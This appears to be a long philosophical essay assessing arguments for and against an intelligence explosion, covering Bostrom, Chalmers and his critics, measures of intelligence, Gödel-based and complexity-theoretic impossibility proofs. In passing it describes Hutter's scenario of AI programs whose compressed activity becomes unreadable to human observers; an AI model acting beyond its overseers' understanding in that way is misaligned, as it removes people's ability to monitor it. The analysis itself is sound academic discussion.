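*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, describes a "computing overhang" that would make the first of these especially powerful. If computers keep getting cheaper while the right algorithms prove very hard to find, cheap hardware will be abundant by the time someone finds them. Copies of the new AI could then quickly outnumber people.

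Bostrom expects optimization power to rise at the same time. A system near human level would attract money and researchers, and later it might reach what he calls the crossover, the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself. If such a system devotes all its intelligence to improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, the formula gives exponential growth, as one would expect from the proportionality thesis. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, growth is only quadratic but still has no upper limit.

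In Bostrom's most dramatic illustration, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Before the crossover, the system doubles in capability every 18 months. Afterwards, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. Bostrom meant this only as an example, but he concluded that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, and he did not exclude decades.

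Two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance look much weaker now. He thought a system that reached human level could then improve quickly by using cheap hardware and online text. An early comment on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would already have used both to reach that level. Developers have since trained language models on much of the internet with enormous amounts of computing power. Hardware can still improve, but developers have already used most of the gains Bostrom imagined.

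The guide also gives an example of a useful product that is far from the crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. A strong feedback loop requires a system to do most of the work that goes into its successor.

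### What the critics attacked

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses to Chalmers's paper, and his 2012 reply covers 26 of them. By his count, about four commentators wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. These counts are weak evidence of expert opinion in general because the journal chose many of the contributors.

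Most objections were to the equivalence premise. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the editor's overview of the symposium, reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is computational. The AI researcher Francis Heylighen argued that a brain cannot be separated from its surroundings, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone can simulate physical processes as closely as emulation requires. Chalmers replied to Heylighen that people could simulate the surroundings too, or give the AI a robot body. That would take more work, but he had allowed centuries for it.

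Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued that nobody could design a mind better than a human one without first completely understanding the human mind. Chalmers answered that emulation could copy a brain without much theory, and that machine learning might work quite differently from human intelligence. Developers have since built highly capable machine learning systems without a complete understanding of the human mind, which supports Chalmers on this point.

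The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises but thought the conclusion too weak to matter. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and he argued that this trend and cultural progress would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers objected that Hanson had ignored the time limit. At three points a decade, average scores would rise by 90 points in three centuries, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but not superintelligence.

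Drew McDermott, also an AI researcher, came closest to the central issue. He objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, as the halving series does. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, because each system must exceed the last by at least δ. The reply is correct, but a critic can then reject step 2 by denying that every system will be able to produce such a successor. Chalmers added that if he was wrong about the limits of intelligence, a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would still be far beyond us, even if its only advantages were speed and numbers. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

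The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci attacked the argument as a whole after hearing Chalmers present it at the City University of New York. In a scathing review on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and had given no positive reasons for his premises, leaving others to refute them. Chalmers answers much of this in the published paper. He defines the three levels, argues for each premise, and rejects the extrapolation from computing power that Pigliucci thought he had heard in the talk. But the definitions all use the word "intelligence", so they don't resolve Pigliucci's doubt that anyone can measure intelligence well enough to tell AI from AI+.

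Pigliucci also thought that "absent defeaters" made the claim empty, as if Chalmers had said that a claim is true unless something proves it false. But Chalmers defines defeaters narrowly enough that the claim could turn out to be wrong. Suppose AI+ systems with ample motivation and resources spent a century trying to design better successors and failed. No defeater would explain the failure, so the amplification premise would be false.

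However, the qualification limits what Chalmers can conclude. Even if his argument is sound, it shows only that a singularity will come if no defeater prevents it, so someone who expects a world war or a lasting ban can accept every premise and still expect no singularity. A sound argument would rule out conceptual and physical impossibility, because removing defeaters cannot bring about something that logic or the laws of nature forbid. It would not entirely rule out practical impossibility, because Chalmers counts limited resources among the possible defeaters. If each new generation of AI needed more energy or money than anyone could ever supply, his conclusion would still be true, but a singularity would be practically impossible.

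## The view that the idea itself is incoherent

Some critics think the word "singularity" doesn't describe anything that could happen, even without practical obstacles such as a war or an energy shortage. They argue that "far more intelligent than a human" has no meaning, that calling any machine intelligent misuses the word, that nothing can make a thing cleverer than itself, or that nobody could ever observe an intelligence explosion.

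To show that the singularity is conceptually impossible, a critic has to find a contradiction that remains under every reasonable definition of the terms. Often a defender can remove the contradiction with a better definition that still describes machines far surpassing people. In that case, the critic has shown only that the claim was badly worded and needs restating.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

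In the 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller objected to the assumption that intelligence puts all agents in a total order, in which any two either tie or have one ranked above the other. People can be ranked this way by height but not by overall talent, since one person may be the better cook and another the better chess player.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the complaint further in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He objects that technical people tend to draw intelligence as a single line, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, as if it were loudness in decibels, which makes it easy to imagine turning it up. On his website, The Technium, Kelly lists five "heresies", the first of which is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Only this one claims that the idea is incoherent. Another, that cost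 will limit the emulation of human thinking, is a practical objection.

An invented example shows how much of the objection is right. Suppose a person and two AI systems each attempt 100 tasks in each of four skills. The table shows how many each completes per skill.

| Skill | Person | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 80 | 95 |
| Programming | 50 | 90 | 95 |
| Chip design | 30 | 70 | 20 |
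| Negotiation | 60 | 85 | 30 |

System B beats the person at all four skills, so any overall score that rewards all four will put B ahead, however the skills are weighted. System C's rank depends on the weights. If the skills count equally, C averages 60 and the person 45. If chip design and negotiation count four times as much as the other two, C drops to 39 and the person stays at 45. Until someone chooses the weights, there is no answer to which of the two is more intelligent. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. Kelly's objection is correct about C, but B is smarter than the person in a clear sense.

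The standard definitions of superintelligence only require comparing machines with people activity by activity. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The criticism that the idea is incoherent therefore applies more to Bostrom's graph than to his definition.

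One remaining difficulty is that somebody has to choose which activities count. People don't beat mice at everything (mice have a better sense of smell), so requiring superiority at "all" activities is too strict, and the list has to contain the tasks that matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 2012 that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something people care about, which is enough to make the conclusion important.

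The other difficulty is the word "far". The table puts B above the person but doesn't show how far above. Chalmers's definition of AI++ compares two distances, from mouse to human and from human to machine, but a partial order contains no distances. A defender can get around this by setting a margin for each skill, such as requiring a machine to do in a day what takes the best human team a year. The margin is arbitrary, but a machine could meet it without contradiction.

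### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a similar dispute in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

LeCun argues that people only seem general to themselves. His example is chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because the brain lacks the memory to search enough possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his explanation that people are general across the problems they can imagine, but that there are many they cannot imagine. The article also gives the reply that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially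 compared with a calculator.

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

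LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that even if the brain could in theory learn anything computable, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They want researchers to drop the goal of general intelligence and aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do useful things humans can't. They propose judging systems by how quickly they learn a new task.

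LeCun's goal comes close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. AI research is one of the important things that humans do, so a system that met the goal could learn to do it better than they can. LeCun keeps the idea of a machine that outperforms people, even though his rejection of the word "general" may make him sound like an ally of Kelly's.

One theorem that the paper cites does make superintelligence contradictory, if the word means doing better than people on average across all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem of 1997 implies that if every possible problem counts equally, no algorithm performs better on average than any other. Suppose you have to predict the third of three coin tosses from the first two. There are eight possible sequences, and each pair of opening tosses is followed by heads in one and tails in another, so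 any rule you adopt will be right in exactly four. But a test like this is a poor measure of intelligence, since most of its problems have no pattern to find and people do no better on it than mice.

### A scale for every possible agent

It is possible to put every agent on one scale without running into this theorem. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a measure that he had developed with Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give simpler environments more weight:

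Υ(agent) = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × V.

Here V is the agent's expected success in an environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. Every agent gets a score between 0 and 1, so Υ gives the kind of total order that Müller thought Kurzweil and Bostrom had assumed without argument.

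This refutes the claim that no consistent scale could rank all intelligent agents, but it doesn't make Υ the right scale. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure K, and other measures would rank some agents differently. Υ is also impractical. Legg and Hutter admitted that turning their definition into a usable test would take more work, and Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could do well across so many environments. A stronger objection to a single scale is that many are possible and there is no good reason to prefer one.

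The Υ scale also has a maximum. Hutter calls the agent with the highest possible score AIXI, and no computer could run it. He notes that, at face value, an upper limit would make an intelligence explosion impossible. For example, in a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, nobody could play more intelligently than someone who never makes a mistake, however fast computers became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. That search is far too large to carry out, so programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

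The limit rules out some ways of describing a singularity. If people score more than 0.01 on this scale, nothing can be a hundred times as intelligent as a person, because its score would have to exceed 1. Chalmers used a multiple like this in his amplification argument, so a defender has to give up either the multiple or the scale. Changing the scale is easy. If *I* is a score between 0 and 1, then 1/(1 − *I*) turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and it grows without limit as *I* approaches 1. Hutter considers this a mathematical trick in the case of chess, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only slightly better. He adds that a tiny lead near the top might still decide everything, as split seconds do in a race.

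Whether a singularity is possible depends on how far performance can improve beyond the human level. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the best possible performance, but he can't rule it out. How close they are depends on how well people actually perform, which we can't determine from a definition of intelligence.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers anticipated the objection that there is no such thing as intelligence, and in 2010 he rebuilt his argument without it. In place of intelligence, Chalmers uses two capacities that he calls G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. H is something people care about, such as skill at a certain kind of reasoning. Write G′ for the highest level of G that a system could give to something it creates. The argument needs three conditions:

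1. People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
2. If one system has more G than another, its G′ is greater by at least the same ratio.
3. For any level of H, however high, there is a level of G that guarantees it.

Suppose that people have a G of 1 and can build a system with a G of 1.1. That system has 1.1 times as much G as people, so by the second condition the best system it can build has at least 1.1 times as much G as the best that people can build, which is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The next generation reaches 1.331. As before, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. If the level of H that people care about requires a thousandfold rise in G, reaching that level takes 73 generations.

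In this version, System C in the table might begin an explosion if G is programming ability, because C completes almost twice as many programming tasks as the person. C is not more intelligent than the person in any clear sense, but the first machine in the series does not have to be better than people at everything.

However, the new version's second condition is the proportionality thesis applied to G, which is as doubtful as it was for intelligence. The condition also compares ratios, so someone still has to measure G with a number. That is easier for a narrow skill than for intelligence as a whole, but programming also involves several skills, such as designing software and finding bugs.

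Kelly's point about many dimensions has most force against the third condition, because if that condition fails, Chalmers's correlation obstacle applies. Most abilities people care about do not amplify themselves, so they would explode only if linked to something that does. Chalmers thinks such a link is more plausible for science than for happiness.

People's abilities tend to be correlated. *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on AI ethics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers Müller by comparing intelligence to physical fitness. Some people are better at sprinting and others at the high jump, but the two are correlated strongly enough for us to say roughly how fit someone is. Many psychologists think the same of mental abilities and call the common factor *g*. Chalmers warns that such correlations among humans may not hold for machines. The history of AI supports this warning, since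 computers mastered chess, which people find hard, long before robots could move around as well as a cat. So it is reasonable to expect machines with uneven abilities, like System C. But how abilities are correlated in machines is an empirical question, so the objection becomes a doubt about whether a singularity will happen.

Chalmers makes a similar substitution when critics say that his idea of intelligence leaves something out. At the 2012 symposium, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn argued that information always depends on context, which makes intelligence harder to define, as Awret summarises it. Heylighen suggested that a machine without values would improve more and more slowly. Chalmers answered that the argument works just as well if "intelligence" means understanding. He also said that designers could give an AI a culture and the rich environment that Heylighen thinks values come from.

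The philosopher Jesse Prinz was also sceptical, but his argument assumes that the idea makes sense. He argued that if a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings will create so many simulated people that we are probably simulated ourselves, and our creators will prevent our singularity by destroying us before we become a threat to them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, like computer jobs left overnight, and would pose little danger to whoever ran them.

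### Is "intelligent machine" a category mistake?

*Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2024 essay on Oxford University Press's blog, argues that the idea of AI is a category mistake, meaning that it applies a description to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks how much Tuesday weighs. The essay defines human intelligence as a grasp of meaningful relations in the world, which depends on having a body, experience and a language. Algorithms have no body and no world, it argues, so no amount of computing power can take them across the "ontological barrier" between code and intelligence. It says people can imagine intelligent computers only because Alan Turing and later researchers redefined intelligence as problem solving.

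Searle reached a related conclusion in 1980, that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back sensible answers without understanding a word. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that "computers given the right programs can be literally said to understand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic stored list of sensible conversations.

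Even if all of this is correct and machines never understand anything, an intelligence explosion is still possible in Chalmers's sense, which covers only what a system does and is disposed to do. Stated without the word "intelligent", the whole claim is that machines design machines that are better at designing machines, until they outperform people by a wide margin at science, engineering and most other mental work. Searle's room gives good answers by assumption, so if the questions were about chip design, a factory could build chips from them. The essay may be right that this redefines intelligence, but the events described would still not be contradictory.

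The essay also makes a claim about ability when it quotes Dreyfus's description of intelligence as "knowing one's way around in the world". If a machine needed a body or lived experience for this and didn't have it, the machine would fail at tasks people can do. These failures would show up in its behaviour, so Chalmers's measure would register them. The problem would be a practical obstacle, whether or not engineers could overcome it with robots.

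Measuring a machine's intelligence by its behaviour does not show whether it is conscious or whether switching it off would wrong it. Chalmers believes that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a person would share the important inner aspects of a mind, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on this. Goldfeder and colleagues set Searle's objection aside because it gives engineers nothing to test. The objection is harder to dismiss for Vinge, whose definition of the Singularity requires new *minds*, and for Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines. If Searle is right, their versions may never come true even if machines outperform everyone.

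Test results can also mislead, since a system may do well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. This is a good reason to test widely. It is also why Chalmers includes dispositions, which cover what a system would do in situations nobody has tried.

Müller and Cannon show that the choice of definition can greatly affect other arguments. They distinguish general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, from instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching given goals. They argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival is invalid because it uses the general sense in one premise and the instrumental sense in another. They think superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect in the general sense of "intelligence", and their criticism does not extend to the singularity itself.

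### Can a maker create something cleverer than itself?

The idea that a maker cannot make something more intelligent than itself has long had appeal. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark can seem to imply that a machine can contain no more intelligence than its designers put into it. Aleksander's claim that designers would first need to understand their own minds completely is similar. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, has offered a mathematical version of the argument based on the theory of computation.

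As a general principle about causes, the idea is false. Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced people. Even if evolution isn't really a maker and the principle applies only to intelligent designers, they can set up a process of selection too. Programmers have evolved perfect strategies for noughts and crosses, as Hutter mentions, without working out the strategies themselves.

Game programs are the clearest counterexamples. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, it is no longer very hard to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest human player ever. Few people who could write one would last long against him. Müller and Cannon describe the Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero as superintelligent within their games. These examples are consistent with Lovelace's remark, because the programmers knew how to order a machine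 to search or to learn and did not need to know which moves it would find.

Someone could restrict the principle again and say that no maker can create something cleverer than itself *in general*. The game programs don't refute this, because they are good at only one kind of thing. But nobody has derived a contradiction from the idea of a broader machine that surpasses its makers, and System B in the table is a consistent description of one. The restricted principle is a prediction about how far engineers will get. It could be right, in which case the first step from AI to AI+ would fail for practical or physical reasons.

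### Would anyone notice, and would it only be speed?

Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis and thinks a technological explosion this century is possible, but he doubts that anyone would experience it as an explosion of *intelligence*.

Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world on ever faster computers. People outside would at first be able to record what was happening and study it in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Later they would not understand it at all, because the programs would have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. He calls this an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer. In an outward explosion, the computers spread and use up more and more matter. Outsiders would notice that, but mainly as a danger to escape.

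The programs might not notice an intelligence explosion either. If their thoughts and their simulated surroundings sped up at the same rate, life would feel normal, and only the world outside would seem to slow down. If the extra computing power were used to add inhabitants, each would be no more intelligent than before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter doubts that this effect continues as groups grow. He asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither the programs nor outside observers perceive one.

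Chalmers expects more to be visible than Hutter does. An inward explosion would probably still affect the outside world, and the programs could compare themselves with slower processes. Better algorithms would also change how the programs thought, which they could notice even if everything sped up together. People often recognise ability that they cannot follow. A weak chess player can tell that a program is stronger by losing to it, and an engineer can test a machine's design for a turbine without understanding how the machine arrived at it. Even if Hutter is right that nobody could observe the late stages, they could still happen unless only observable events are real, and few people accept that premise about the distant past or the inside of a black hole.

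Hutter's worry about speed is harder to dismiss. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, but not because they think faster. If two programs always give the same answers and one is quicker, it seems odd to call the quicker one more intelligent. Chalmers agrees and stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. But extra speed often improves quality too, because many AI programs give better answers when they have more computing power. A chess program on a faster computer, for example, will find better moves in the same three minutes. Other programs stop improving after a while, and more power then brings only quicker answers.

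If a thinker speeds up but its surroundings don't, it can reflect for longer on each observation, but it receives less new information per hour of its own time. Speeding up only the surroundings gives it more information per decision and less time to think it over. Hutter suspects that both gains eventually run out. For example, a machine that thinks a million times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow.

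Chalmers suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms as well as possible, then stipulating which count as intelligence. If intelligence means what a system can accomplish by a deadline, faster hardware alone could take machines part of the way to a singularity. If speed doesn't count, machines have to find better ways of thinking, generation after generation. Both descriptions of a singularity are consistent, but the second is much more demanding.

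## Attempted proofs that machines cannot reach or exceed human intelligence

Even if the idea of superintelligence is consistent, a mathematical proof might show that no machine can achieve it. Constructing a cube with twice the volume of a given one is easy to describe, but mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can do it with a ruler and compasses. The proof assumes an unmarked ruler, and the task becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it.

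Several writers have tried to prove that machines cannot reach or exceed human intelligence. Each proof starts from a theorem about mathematical objects, such as formal systems or probability distributions, and adds a premise that links those objects to real machines. Critics mostly accept the theorems and dispute the added premises.

### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so explicit that a machine could check every step. It applies to any formal system that can do simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to assign numbers to formulas and proofs, so that a formula about numbers can also be about what the system can prove. He then constructed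 a formula, now called the Gödel sentence, that means "This formula is unprovable in the system."

The system's Gödel sentence means that the system cannot prove that very sentence. If the system could prove it, it could also check the proof and so prove that the sentence is provable, which contradicts the sentence. A consistent system cannot prove both, so it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

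Lucas applies Gödel's theorem to machines by assuming that every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. If so, any consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true but that people can see is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. Penrose later developed the argument, most fully in a 1994 book. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if the argument works, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of humans, even in principle. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), an early reply in the journal *Philosophy*, accepted Lucas's account of the theorem but compared his use of it to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

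Gödel's reasoning shows that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the system itself can prove that conditional statement. To do better than the machine, as Lucas claims people can, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. People often can't tell whether a system is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic and believed in its axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A program as capable as a human mind would be far more complicated than Frege's axioms, and Lucas gives no reason to think that people could see whether it was consistent.

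People also have blind spots of the same kind. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but nobody would conclude that their minds are of a higher type than his.

Another problem with the linking premise is that the theorem applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, whereas an AI system that learns from data can give a wrong answer to a sum and the right answer a minute later. A formal system could describe every step of the program's operation, but its theorems would be about what the program outputs. The program's answers about arithmetic could still contradict each other, as people's can.

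Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Even if he is right, that doesn't refute Chalmers's emulation argument, which can work without an ordinary computer. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, but he allowed that it might work through "subsymbolic" processes like those in neural networks. Chalmers similarly replies that engineers can build systems that use those processes too.

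In his response to Chalmers, Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue against the later steps of the intelligence explosion. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Bringsjord argued that a system at this level can never create one that can compute more, so a series that begins with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. He also held that humans are above this level, which would mean that ordinary AI cannot match human intelligence either.

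Chalmers replied that computing power in this sense is a poor guide to intelligence. Mice, apes, average people and Einstein may all be at the Turing level, despite the enormous differences between them, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that humans are near the top of that level. The theorem also doesn't rule out every kind of creation, because it covers only a program that has nothing beyond its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI with laboratory equipment could issue ordinary instructions for assembling a device that uses those processes.

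### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from the theory of complex systems instead of from logic. Their book appeared in 2022, and a revised edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), keeps its main claim, that "for mathematical reasons" no AI could equal human intelligence. The argument has three premises:

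1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating them requires a mathematical model that predicts their behaviour.
3. They form a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that human-level AI is impossible, and a singularity with it.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean more than a complicated system. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023), the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven features they require. For example, the system's parts and boundaries change over time, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and small differences at the start can lead to large ones later. The weather and the stock market are typical cases.

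The most mathematical of the seven features is non-ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate it with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average result of a round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much as before. Someone who starts with $100 and wins 50 rounds out of 100 finishes with about 50 cents, while the average over all possible players is about $13,000, because a few of them become extremely rich. In a non-ergodic process like this one, an average over many cases does not reveal what will happen to a single case over time.

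Landgrebe and Smith point out that the usual theory of machine learning assumes that the data a system handles in use will have the same distribution as its training data. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep producing new distributions, so excellent results in training do not guarantee good performance in use.

This is a sound warning, but the lack of a guarantee does not prove that a system will fail. The gamble is non-ergodic but very easy to model. A few lines of code can calculate both the average result across all players and the typical player's result. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone does not make those systems impossible to model.

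Simon also questions whether coping with a complex world requires an accurate model of it. People cope with hurricanes only to a limited extent, and their best tools are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are enough for coping, machines can use them too. If they aren't, people can't cope either, so human-level intelligence doesn't require the ability to cope.

Simon also finds an ambiguity in "emulation". Forecasters need an accurate model of a particular hurricane to predict where it will reach land, but to study hurricanes in general, they can simulate one that never existed but behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, even if nobody can copy a particular person's brain closely enough to predict that person's behavior, engineers might still build a new system with human-level intelligence. Simon adds that digital systems may have the seven features too. For instance, neural networks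 change as they train, and training can get stuck in one region of the possible settings, which is a kind of non-ergodicity.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) disputes the premise that human-level intelligence requires emulation. Programs can sort a list using different procedures and get the same result. Likewise, a machine could do what people do without copying how they do it, and it wouldn't have to do it perfectly. A self-driving car, for example, can be as safe as human drivers and still have accidents.

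Rapaport mainly objects to the word "cannot". He distinguishes an "epistemic cannot", meaning that nobody knows a suitable method today, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second and compare their result to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, only a survey of methods that fall short and the opinions of eminent physicists that nothing better will come. *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022) reports Smith's statement that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. Earlier mathematicians could not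 have foreseen calculus, so the comparison leaves some room for another such revolution.

The 2026 essay responds to two theoretical arguments that a computer could do whatever a brain does. The first relies on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as required. Landgrebe and Smith rightly reply that the existence of such a network does not mean that training will find it. The second relies on a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain this way would require knowing the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

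In this second reply, Landgrebe and Smith claim only "in-practice unobtainability", meaning that people will never obtain the necessary models. They write that they do not claim a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once the system is known. They also concede that people are entirely physical and can respond well to situations they have never met. So at least one kind of physical system does what they think machines cannot, without anyone having first written a mathematical model of it.

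Landgrebe and Smith predict that properly designed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training data. AI systems proved new theorems in 2026, which is strong evidence against this prediction because the proofs did not exist when the systems were trained.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program could in principle reproduce it. But it argues that finding that program by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time.

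Their argument features an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer enjoys. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

probability of a human-like response ≥ chance + ε.

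For example, if people might respond to a situation in two of eight possible ways, chance is 25%. The margin ε can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. The method also does not have to succeed every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They measure the complexity of a situation by *n*, the number of bits needed to describe it, and count a method as tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million of them, which a computer running a billion steps per second would finish in a thousandth of a second. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

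The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example pairs a string of bits with a single bit. The task is to determine whether some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, given that one of these is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

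Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could solve the puzzle as follows:

1. Give the puzzle's examples to the method as if they were records of human behaviour.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect predictor exists. If it does not, answer that none does.

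Since nobody can solve the puzzle quickly, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist either. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual use but will go wrong in a vast number of situations.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in step 1. The puzzle's examples can come from any distribution that a fast program could generate, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. A method might therefore fail on the puzzle and still learn human behaviour well. The proof rules out only a method that can learn from every such distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn.

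Guerzhoy shows that the mathematics of the argument stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. If the argument worked, it would therefore also prove that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even prove that no machine can learn to separate dark images from bright ones.

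The mistake is to treat a bound on the worst case as a bound on every case. A worst-case theorem shows that any fast method will fail on some inputs, but not that those inputs ever come up. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method when every condition has the form "this or that". Human behaviour has plenty of structure too. Chess players follow the rules of the game, and speakers mostly follow a grammar. A learning method whose built-in assumptions suit that structure may succeed where a blind search would fail.

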